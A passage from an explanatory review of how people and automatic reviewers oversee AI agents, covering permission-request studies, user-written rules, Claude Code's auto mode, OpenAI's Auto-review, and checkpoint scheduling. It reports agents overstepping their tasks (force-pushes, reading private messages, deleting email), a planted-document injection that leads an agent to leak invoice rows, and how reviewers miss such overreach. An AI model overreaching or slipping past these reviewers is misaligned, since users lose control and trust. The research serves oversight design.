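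Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including more information in permission requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a normal request would not show the problem.

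Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the request and made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
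| The same facts, with the consequence stated in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last version told people that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, so they didn't have to work this out from the log. This may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but with only 20 people in each group, the estimate was imprecise. After statistical adjustment, it ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the plain statement than with the log.

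Every other request these volunteers saw was unsafe, which would probably keep anyone alert. A user who has just approved 50 harmless requests may not read the explanation at all. Stating the consequence instead of giving the short description would also increase the time needed for 50 requests from about 14 minutes to 28, at the median speeds in the table. Better explanations are therefore more practical when there are fewer requests.

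Changing how requests look could also help. Vance and colleagues found in an earlier study that four variations of a warning were enough to sustain attention, but they tested security warnings, not requests from agents.

### Grouping similar actions

An agent can ask for permission less often if one answer covers a group of similar actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers limited forms of "always allow". For example, a user might let the agent search one project folder, and ConLeash would ask again if the agent tried to search elsewhere. A similar option might have let Matt Robb allow Muse to send his address only to buyers whose offers he had accepted.

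Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and the usual choice between "allow", "deny" and "always allow". With ConLeash, where "always allow" had a clear limit, they chose it in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with the usual version. ConLeash didn't need to ask about 41.9% of tool calls because earlier answers covered them. Before the test, only three of the 16 said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss them. A limit reduces the harm this habit can do. The results show which options people chose and preferred, but not whether they became better at refusing harmful actions.

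Another approach is to ask for approval at a few points during a task. Salerno and colleagues cite *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end. A single confirmation interrupts users least, but by then an early mistake may have affected every later step.

### Asking less often

Anthropic's early and late refusal rates suggest that people would give each request more attention if they saw fewer of them. But even the early rate was only 17%, so showing fewer requests would probably still fail most of the time if the requests were no more informative. They would also need to stand out and be easy to check.

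Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment supports both points. Of the people who saw only the opening warning, 8.6% noticed a problem, compared with 20.0% of those who had a constant reminder beside the agent's replies and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious. In a search task, where the result was easy to check, the alert raised the rate from 9.8% with only the opening warning to 50%. In trip planning, where people had to go through an itinerary, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, partly because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. The alerts also made some people who missed the problem trust the agent more, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was looking after them.

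Somebody still has to decide which requests are unnecessary. Users may not want to do this in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* set most of their standing rules to "ask". Software could instead learn from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that these may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a real preference. If the parent approves 40 emails without reading them, an agent that learns from those approvals may send the next one without asking.

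## Can standing rules or an automatic reviewer replace case-by-case approval?

Because people often approve actions they should refuse, designers have looked for ways to ask them less often. Users can write standing rules in advance or leave the decisions to an automatic reviewer. In August 2026, Ting Yan compared both with case-by-case approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* and found that the people who wrote their own rules got the least protection.

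### One simulated day, three designs

Yan recruited US residents online and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. In about 11 minutes, each of the 113 people in the analysis supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

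Under the first design, 34 people allowed or denied every action. Under the second, a model first checked each action against the user's task, approved eight, and passed the other ten to the 44 people in this group. Under the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions had none of these consequences, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, and ran automatically.

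Because Yan's categories describe what an action does, one rule about spending can cover an airline, a taxi app and a shop.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
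| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The great majority of necessary actions went ahead under all three designs, so the two that blocked more overreach did not do so by stopping everything.

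Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited extra people for the rules group only. Without the extra recruits, both gaps were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points), but the rules group had only 16 people.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Only the other 26 settled the decision in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories, which left them with something close to case-by-case approval.

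The group faced 245 overreaches, seven per person. The rules blocked 31 and let 15 through, and the remaining 199 went to the users for approval. The users approved 133 of those, so they had approved most of the 148 overreaches that went ahead.

This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. Part of the gap in approval rates arises because people who had chosen "never" saw no request to refuse. But that can't explain all of it, because even counting the overreaches that the rules blocked, 60.4% of overreaches went ahead in this group, compared with 40.3% among people who approved each action. Perhaps people who had set limits assumed that any request they then saw was within those limits, but the experiment can't test that.

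The result also counts against the idea that people will judge requests more carefully if they see fewer of them. The rule-writers saw about seven fewer requests than the first group but approved more overreach. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who faces a hundred.

The table below gives the share of people who approved each overreach when asked.

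| Overreach | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
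| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

"Overreach" here means any action that went beyond the task, and people may have welcomed some of the extras. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and it is hard to call that a mistake. Excluding that call, people who reviewed each action blocked about 68% of the overreach. Someone who buys the insurance may want insurance, especially when the money is imaginary. But the rule-writers' approvals did not always match what they had said they wanted. 17 of the 35 approved at least one action of a kind they had answered "never" to at the start.

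There were good reasons to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride, and an "automatic" rule would have allowed the lounge pass purchase. For private information, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there too, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. Even people with settled views hesitated to commit to a rule. In 22 cases, someone gave the same firm answer, "automatically" or "never", to both opening questions about a category, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule. Some people in the software industry are reluctant too, as 22.4% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues refuse blanket permission and prefer a request every time.

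Yan suggests narrower rules, based on the recipient, amount or purpose, and a preview of which actions a rule would send back to the user for approval. For the Lisbon trip, the parent could allow payments of up to $2,000 to the chosen airline and refuse all others. That rule would settle most decisions, unlike "ask before spending", which settles none. But the parent probably couldn't tell the two rules apart by how they felt to use. Yan's participants reported high levels of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

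### Sorting tools by consequence

To apply a rule about spending in a real product, software must identify which tools spend money. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its MCP server. It uses a language model to label each tool's consequences from the tool's name, description and required inputs, then applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. The experiment with people used fixed labels that Yan had checked, so mistakes by this program did not affect the results.

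Yan separately tested the program on tools that three people had labelled by hand, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the people's full set of action labels for 69% and their main label for 90%. Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, using all 120 labelled tools. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's least confident cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

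The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels on different runs. Ten clear cases always got the same labels. A user's "never delete" rule could therefore have gaps that the user couldn't see and that might change when the program labelled a tool again. The labels also apply to a whole tool, so if one tool can both read and delete files, they don't show which the agent is about to do. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to protect a user by itself.

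### What auto mode checks

Auto mode in Claude Code uses a model in a different way. The automatic reviewer looks at the particular action the agent proposes and compares it with what the user has asked for. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order of the checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action still stops it, and a rule to ask still produces a request. Rules that would allow almost any command have no effect until the user leaves auto mode.
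2. With a few exceptions, Claude can read files and edit those in the working folder without review. The first time it wants to read a file outside that folder, it asks the user.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, requests to connected services and the start of any sub-agent.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

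When an action is blocked, the user is notified and can approve it for another attempt from a list of blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. A user who never sets an "ask" rule may therefore go a whole session with hardly any approval requests.

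The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the company removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

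The reviewer also treats limits the user states in conversation as reasons to block an action. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block a deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude decides the condition has been met. Summer Yue had no second check of this kind when she told OpenClaw not to delete her email. However, the reviewer finds limits by rereading the conversation each time, so it can miss one that was lost when the software shortened the context. To guarantee that an action is blocked, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids it.

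### False alarms and misses

The reviewer first runs a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later.

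| | Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | Real overreaches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because an agent wrongly blocked on one action in twelve would be tiresome to use, while at a rate of 0.4%, a false alarm usually means one more attempt. The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer has also moved to a newer model since Anthropic published these figures.

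In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's earlier words as permission for more than they covered. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work. The reviewer classifies the force-push as risky but treats the request to clean up as consent. It can make the same mistake with an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

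People also misjudge how broadly to read an instruction. If a parent says "sort out the hotel", one human assistant might ask for a quieter room and another might cancel the booking. An automatic reviewer is supposed to notice when the agent has chosen the broader reading, but this is hard because the user often meant the broader one.

Anthropic's current settings guide explains how specific users have to be when they authorise an action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers one action. These standards are meant to prevent the typical miss, in which the reviewer reads an approval too broadly, but a model still has to apply them to whatever the user wrote.

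### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

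Unlike the experiment with 1,053 testers, this comparison includes real projects with consequences. But users chose their own mode. Someone about to work on a live database might well switch to manual approval, and any harm in that session would then count against manual approval even if the task was the cause. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, and the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. The comparison fits the view that auto mode prevents more harm than the typical user does, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

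Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and extended this to all plans by late 2026. Exceptions that still start in manual mode include organisations with Anthropic's settings for protected health data and unattended runs, where Claude Code blocks any action that would need approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Automatic review has already spread beyond programming, as Anthropic's browser agent also lets users choose between manual and automatic approval.

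The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that relies more on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex can act without review inside the sandbox. If it needs to go further, for example by using the internet, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

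In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran within the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

In a larger sample of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. That rate alone shows that the reviewer is convenient, not that it is safe, just as a 97% approval rate among people doesn't prove they are careless. The evidence on safety comes from invented cases in which the agent went too far, such as by deleting data or weakening security. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of real overreaches, but the two rates are hard to compare because the companies used different cases, and invented ones may be easier to recognise.

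After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. It stops the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Auto-review is not the default. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, desktop app users have to enable it in the settings, and OpenAI recommends starting with ordinary approval requests for most tasks.

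### Do the two experiments conflict?

In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% in the group with automatic review. Taken at face value, the first result supports replacing people with an automatic reviewer, but the second shows no benefit from doing so.

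| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers in a coding study | 113 US residents from outside the software industry |
| What they knew | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | That their job was to make decisions about the assistant's actions |
| Requests | One dangerous request per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 10 to 18, of which up to seven were overreach |
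| Kind of action | A clearly dangerous command | An everyday extra, described in plain language |
| What the reviewer could do | Block the action | Allow the action or pass it to the person |

The last row explains most of the conflict. Yan's reviewer could not block anything. It sent all seven overreaches to the users, who approved them 46.1% of the time, so the 53.9% measures the users' decisions. If the reviewer had blocked everything it sent them, no overreach would have gone ahead, but the user would also have lost three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. In both experiments, the model identified most of the actions it was supposed to stop. But seven actions, each judged once, are too few to estimate an error rate, so Yan's result doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's 89%.

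The remaining question is why Yan's participants caught a larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Professional experience can't easily explain it, since testers in a coding study presumably knew more about commands than Yan's participants did. The number of requests explains only a little, because Anthropic's testers refused just 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Two other differences seem more important. Yan told participants to supervise the assistant "like supervising a new assistant", while Anthropic's testers had a coding task to do. Also, more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, which would teach participants to look closely, whereas the testers saw one bad request among many harmless ones. Real use is much more like the testers' situation. Plain language probably helped Yan's participants too, because "post publicly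 that you're going traveling" is easier to understand than many shell commands. Neither study varied these features separately, so their relative importance is a guess.

The right answers were also less clear in Yan's experiment. A reviewer can block the deletion of a company's data without knowing the user's preferences, but whether to spend $12 on insurance is up to the user. A model that blocked the purchase would be making that decision for them, much like the model that predicted people's data-sharing choices and withheld information they were willing to share. An automatic reviewer is therefore better suited to actions that almost nobody would want than to actions that some people would. The second kind may require narrow rules or a well-timed question.

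The experiments also suggest that a reviewer that refers every doubtful action to the user protects the user only as well as the user judges those actions. Designers could instead have the reviewer block such actions first, as auto mode and Auto-review do, so that overriding a block takes deliberate effort. In auto mode, a written approval has to name the particular action. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and people might get into the habit of overriding blocks just as they do of approving requests.

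### Willison's objection

On the day auto mode appeared, Simon Willison wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the same situation may not always lead to the same decision. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts their files and network connections. After Anthropic published its test results in August, he asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode protects against attacks. He also said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

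OpenAI and Anthropic largely concede that an automatic reviewer cannot guarantee security. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review gives up determinism so that it can judge more complicated situations, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security. They argue that frustrated users otherwise switch the protections off. In OpenAI's internal use, a sizable minority of users had written a rule that let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Anthropic similarly presents auto mode as something to combine with a sandbox and rules that forbid actions outright.

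A sandbox also can't catch some mistakes that a reviewer might, such as the agent using an account it has permission to use to cancel a hotel booking that the parent didn't want canceled. Willison's preference therefore makes more sense for coding, where much of the work can happen inside one folder, than for a personal assistant that works mostly through outside services.

### Can users see why the reviewer decided?

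Michael and Roesner object that users have little insight into or control over automatic reviewers. In Codex, for example, users could switch Auto-review on or off for a whole session but not for individual tools. They argue that a permission system must tell people when and how it uses a language model to make decisions.

Anthropic now lets users read its automatic reviewer's built-in rules, add their own in ordinary language and see which rule led to each block. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users change it, and the reviewer gives Codex a reason for every decision. A programmer can usually find out why an agent stopped.

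Someone without that background would struggle. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason given for a block is the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Editing the rules is also risky. If a user adds a rule to a list in the settings file but leaves out one keyword, the new rule replaces all the built-in rules in that list. Claude Code has a menu for editing the rules and a command that checks custom ones for problems, but a user has to know the rules exist to use either one.

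A fuller explanation would help only if it were accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe actions when a request stated the consequence, but they warn that people could trust a confident, wrong summary too much. They want every claim in a summary to link to evidence the user can inspect, and they propose testing whether people notice false summaries.

Explanations of blocked actions also don't reveal the more dangerous errors, in which the reviewer allows something it should have blocked. The user is notified of a mistaken block and can correct it, but a wrongly allowed action goes ahead without any notification. The parent could study the list of blocked actions every evening and not learn that the agent had cancelled the hotel booking that morning.

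## When should an agent stop and ask?

Some decisions, such as whether to accept a non-refundable fare, depend on the parent's preferences, so an automatic reviewer can't settle them. The agent has to ask while the answer can still affect the outcome, and rarely enough that the parent keeps reading the questions.

### Three reasons to stop

An agent may need to stop because the user's goal is unclear, because the next action has serious consequences, or because the work may have gone wrong. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for messages from agents to people, with a trigger for each case. The agent contacts someone when its confidence in its next action falls below a set level, when it is about to do something irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit.

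| Reason to stop | Example from the trip | What the parent has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is unclear | The school holidays last two weeks and the parent asked for one | A choice |
| The next action has serious consequences | The cheapest fare is non-refundable | Permission, after seeing the terms |
| The work may have gone wrong | The airline's site has shown an error twice and may have charged the card | A judgement about what happened and what to fix |

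An answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others, so a parent who replies "the second week" has not agreed to a non-refundable fare.

Software can often recognise an unclear request or a payment before the agent acts, but mistakes are harder to catch. A limit on the number of steps will stop an agent that keeps reloading the same page, but not one that has booked the wrong week and moved on to the hotel. To catch that kind of mistake, the user has to check when nothing looks wrong. Liang and colleagues demonstrated their format in a single simulated case, in which an agent repaired a faulty online service with an engineer's help, so they don't show how well the triggers work in ordinary use.

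### Weighing an action against an interruption

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a way to combine the approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. He described LookOut, a program that scanned each email a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

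Horvitz starts with the choice between acting and not acting. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which gives four outcomes, each with a value to the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

- Acting: p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)
- Not acting: p × (value of leaving a wanted action undone) + (1 − p) × (value of rightly doing nothing)

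Acting and doing nothing are equally good at one value of p, the probability that the user wants the action, and the program should act only above it. Asking is a third option, usually better than carrying out an unwanted action but slightly worse than carrying out a wanted one without asking. The program then does nothing when p is below a lower threshold, acts when p is above an upper one, and asks in between.

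The thresholds change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, the program can act on weaker evidence because failing to take a wanted action does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

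LookOut also had ways to make a wrong guess less annoying. Horvitz found that several users spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

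### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth 10 to the user if they want it and costs them 200 if they don't. Asking costs 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Act without asking: 10p − 200(1 − p)
- Ask first: 10p − 1
- Do nothing: 0

Acting is better than asking when 200(1 − p) is less than 1, so p must exceed 0.995. Asking is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.1. The agent should therefore ask across nearly the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.995. If the user can undo the action with a loss of 5, acting is better than asking when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, so the threshold for acting without asking falls to 0.8.

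The value of the action, 10, doesn't affect the upper threshold, because the user gets that value whether the agent acts or asks. The choice between acting and asking depends on how the expected harm of an unwanted action compares with the inconvenience of a question. An agent can therefore save the user a question by choosing an action that is easier to undo. If the airline will hold the seats free for a day, the agent can place the hold without asking and let the parent decide later.

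This arithmetic assumes that the user always gives the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Suppose a user catches that share of unwanted actions and approves every wanted one. The expected value of asking is then 10p − 1 − 172.8(1 − p), and asking is the best option only when p is between about 0.951 and 0.963. Below that range, the agent should not take the action. If a user approves almost everything, asking adds very little protection, and an agent that isn't nearly certain the action is wanted should look for a less harmful way to do the job.

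### What an agent can't estimate well

The probability that the user wants an action is hard to estimate. LookOut had to judge only whether somebody wanted their calendar, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages. A personal assistant makes many kinds of decision, some only once a year. A threshold of 0.995 also requires a very precise estimate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 200 actions of some kind are unwanted, a developer would need to see about 600 similar actions in a row, all of them wanted.

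General-purpose models often make the wrong choice between carrying out an action, asking the user and refusing. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tested this choice on 1,436 cases drawn from workplace software and public safety tests. Two language models labelled the right answers, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. The strongest general models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right about 70–73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in 3.7% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, but it went ahead in more than 57% of the cases where it should have asked.

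Chen and colleagues trained a small model for this decision alone, and it kept both kinds of error low. The model uses notes about the user, so a cautious person and a relaxed one can get different decisions about the same action. The developer can also adjust the confidence required to allow an action without asking, but this setting never overrides a refusal. The setting resembles Horvitz's upper threshold, except that it applies to the model's confidence that "go ahead" is the right label, not to the probability that the user wants the action.

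The harm from an unwanted action can be just as hard to judge. Cancelling a hotel room might cost nothing, or it might lose the user the last room near a relative's house. The agent may not have read the cancellation terms and may have no information about the relative.

The burden of answering a question varies too. A question bothers a parent in a meeting more than a parent waiting for a train, and the agent often can't tell which situation the parent is in. Approval fatigue also makes the tenth question of the day more burdensome than the first.

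Errors in these estimates matter most where the possible harm is greatest. If the agent puts p at 0.998 when the true figure is 0.98, it will skip the question required in the example above, at an expected cost of 4 instead of 1. The same error matters very little when undoing the action costs 5. Fixed rules, such as "always ask before paying", therefore make sense for the few actions that could do serious harm, while the agent can rely on its own estimates in the many cases where a mistake does little harm.

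### How often should a user check a long task?

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time, but in a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* began by looking at how people deal with such mistakes. Eight participants supervised Manus, ChatGPT's agent or a browser agent on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet.

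In most of the 40 trials, participants went through the same four stages. They checked whether the final result looked right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from the faulty step. Seven of the eight participants disliked seeing the result only at the end. Most also found that having a button for taking control didn't help them know when to look. One would rather have done the whole task alone than check each of the agent's steps.

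The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the total time needed to finish the task correctly. It uses four quantities:

- the probability that the agent gets each step right
- the time the user needs to confirm that the work so far is correct
- the time the user needs to inspect a single step when looking for an error
- the time the agent needs to redo a step

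The model assumes that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, that the user notices the error at the next checkpoint, and that verified steps don't need to be checked again. The time spent explaining the correction doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to explain it wherever the checkpoints are. The model works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each step.

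Checkpoints take time but can shorten repairs. In the study's simulated shopping task, the agent had eight steps, got each one right 87.5% of the time, and took 20 seconds to redo a step. Suppose that confirming takes 10 seconds, that inspecting a step takes 5, and, for simplicity, that the agent always succeeds on the second attempt. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes seven, so the repair takes 150 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, and the repair takes 70 seconds. Weighting every possible first error by its probability gives the expected time spent on checking and repairs.

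| Checkpoints | Each step is right 87.5% of the time | Each step is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 91 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Two, one every four steps | 74 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Four, one every two steps | 76 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Eight, one after every step | 105 seconds | 82 seconds |

With the less reliable agent, a checkpoint halfway through saves time, but checking every step takes longer than checking only at the end. With the more reliable agent, checking only at the end is fastest. The full model also accounts for repeated mistakes, which would make checking only at the end look worse, especially for the less reliable agent.

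The researchers tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with intermediate checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because people had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. When asked whether the checkpoints disrupted their work, 77% disagreed.

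The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the experiment shows how checkpoints help when an agent fails often. With an agent that rarely fails, users would do the extra checks but save little time, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. Models have improved a lot since the researchers chose their error rates in 2025, so a schedule based on time alone would now include fewer checks on tasks like these.

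Time is also the wrong measure for some mistakes. The model treats a wrong payment as a step to redo, although the parent may never get the money back. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. People's sense of when to check can't reliably replace measured error rates. Some participants wanted few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, although agents often failed at it.

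### Reviewing a plan before the work starts

Early mistakes waste the most time, so it is best to catch them before the agent has done anything. *When Should Users Check?* notes that early errors often come from a badly communicated goal. A plan shows the user how the agent has interpreted the request. If the plan begins with flights for the wrong week of the holidays, the parent can correct the dates in one sentence.

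A plan is also easier to judge than a series of separate actions. A request to pay $900 for a hotel may look fine by itself, but in a plan the parent can see that it would leave too little for the flights. People seem to engage with plans, as Claude Code users reject 39% of them. Research systems such as Magentic-UI let users reject a plan or approve particular steps of it. Some products show a plan but start work without waiting for approval. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, could set out a plan at the start so that users could redirect it while it worked. A user who looks away for a minute may miss that chance.

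Approving a plan mainly helps resolve unclear goals. It guards against serious consequences only if the plan mentions them. The parent can't tell from "Book the cheapest morning flight" that the fare is non-refundable, and the agent may not find out until it reaches the payment page. Plan review also can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, while carrying out the plan. A useful plan for the trip would therefore list the steps that are hard to undo and specify when the agent should stop and ask, such as when the fare is above $2,000.

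A sensible plan is good evidence that the agent has understood the request, but weak evidence that it will carry out the steps correctly. A parent who has spent ten minutes improving the plan might still feel more confident about the execution too. One participant in the checkpoint study compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until the employee had done the task correctly several times. By that standard, the parent should trust the agent to make bookings only after it has made several correctly, however good its plans are.

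### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

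Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can intervene.

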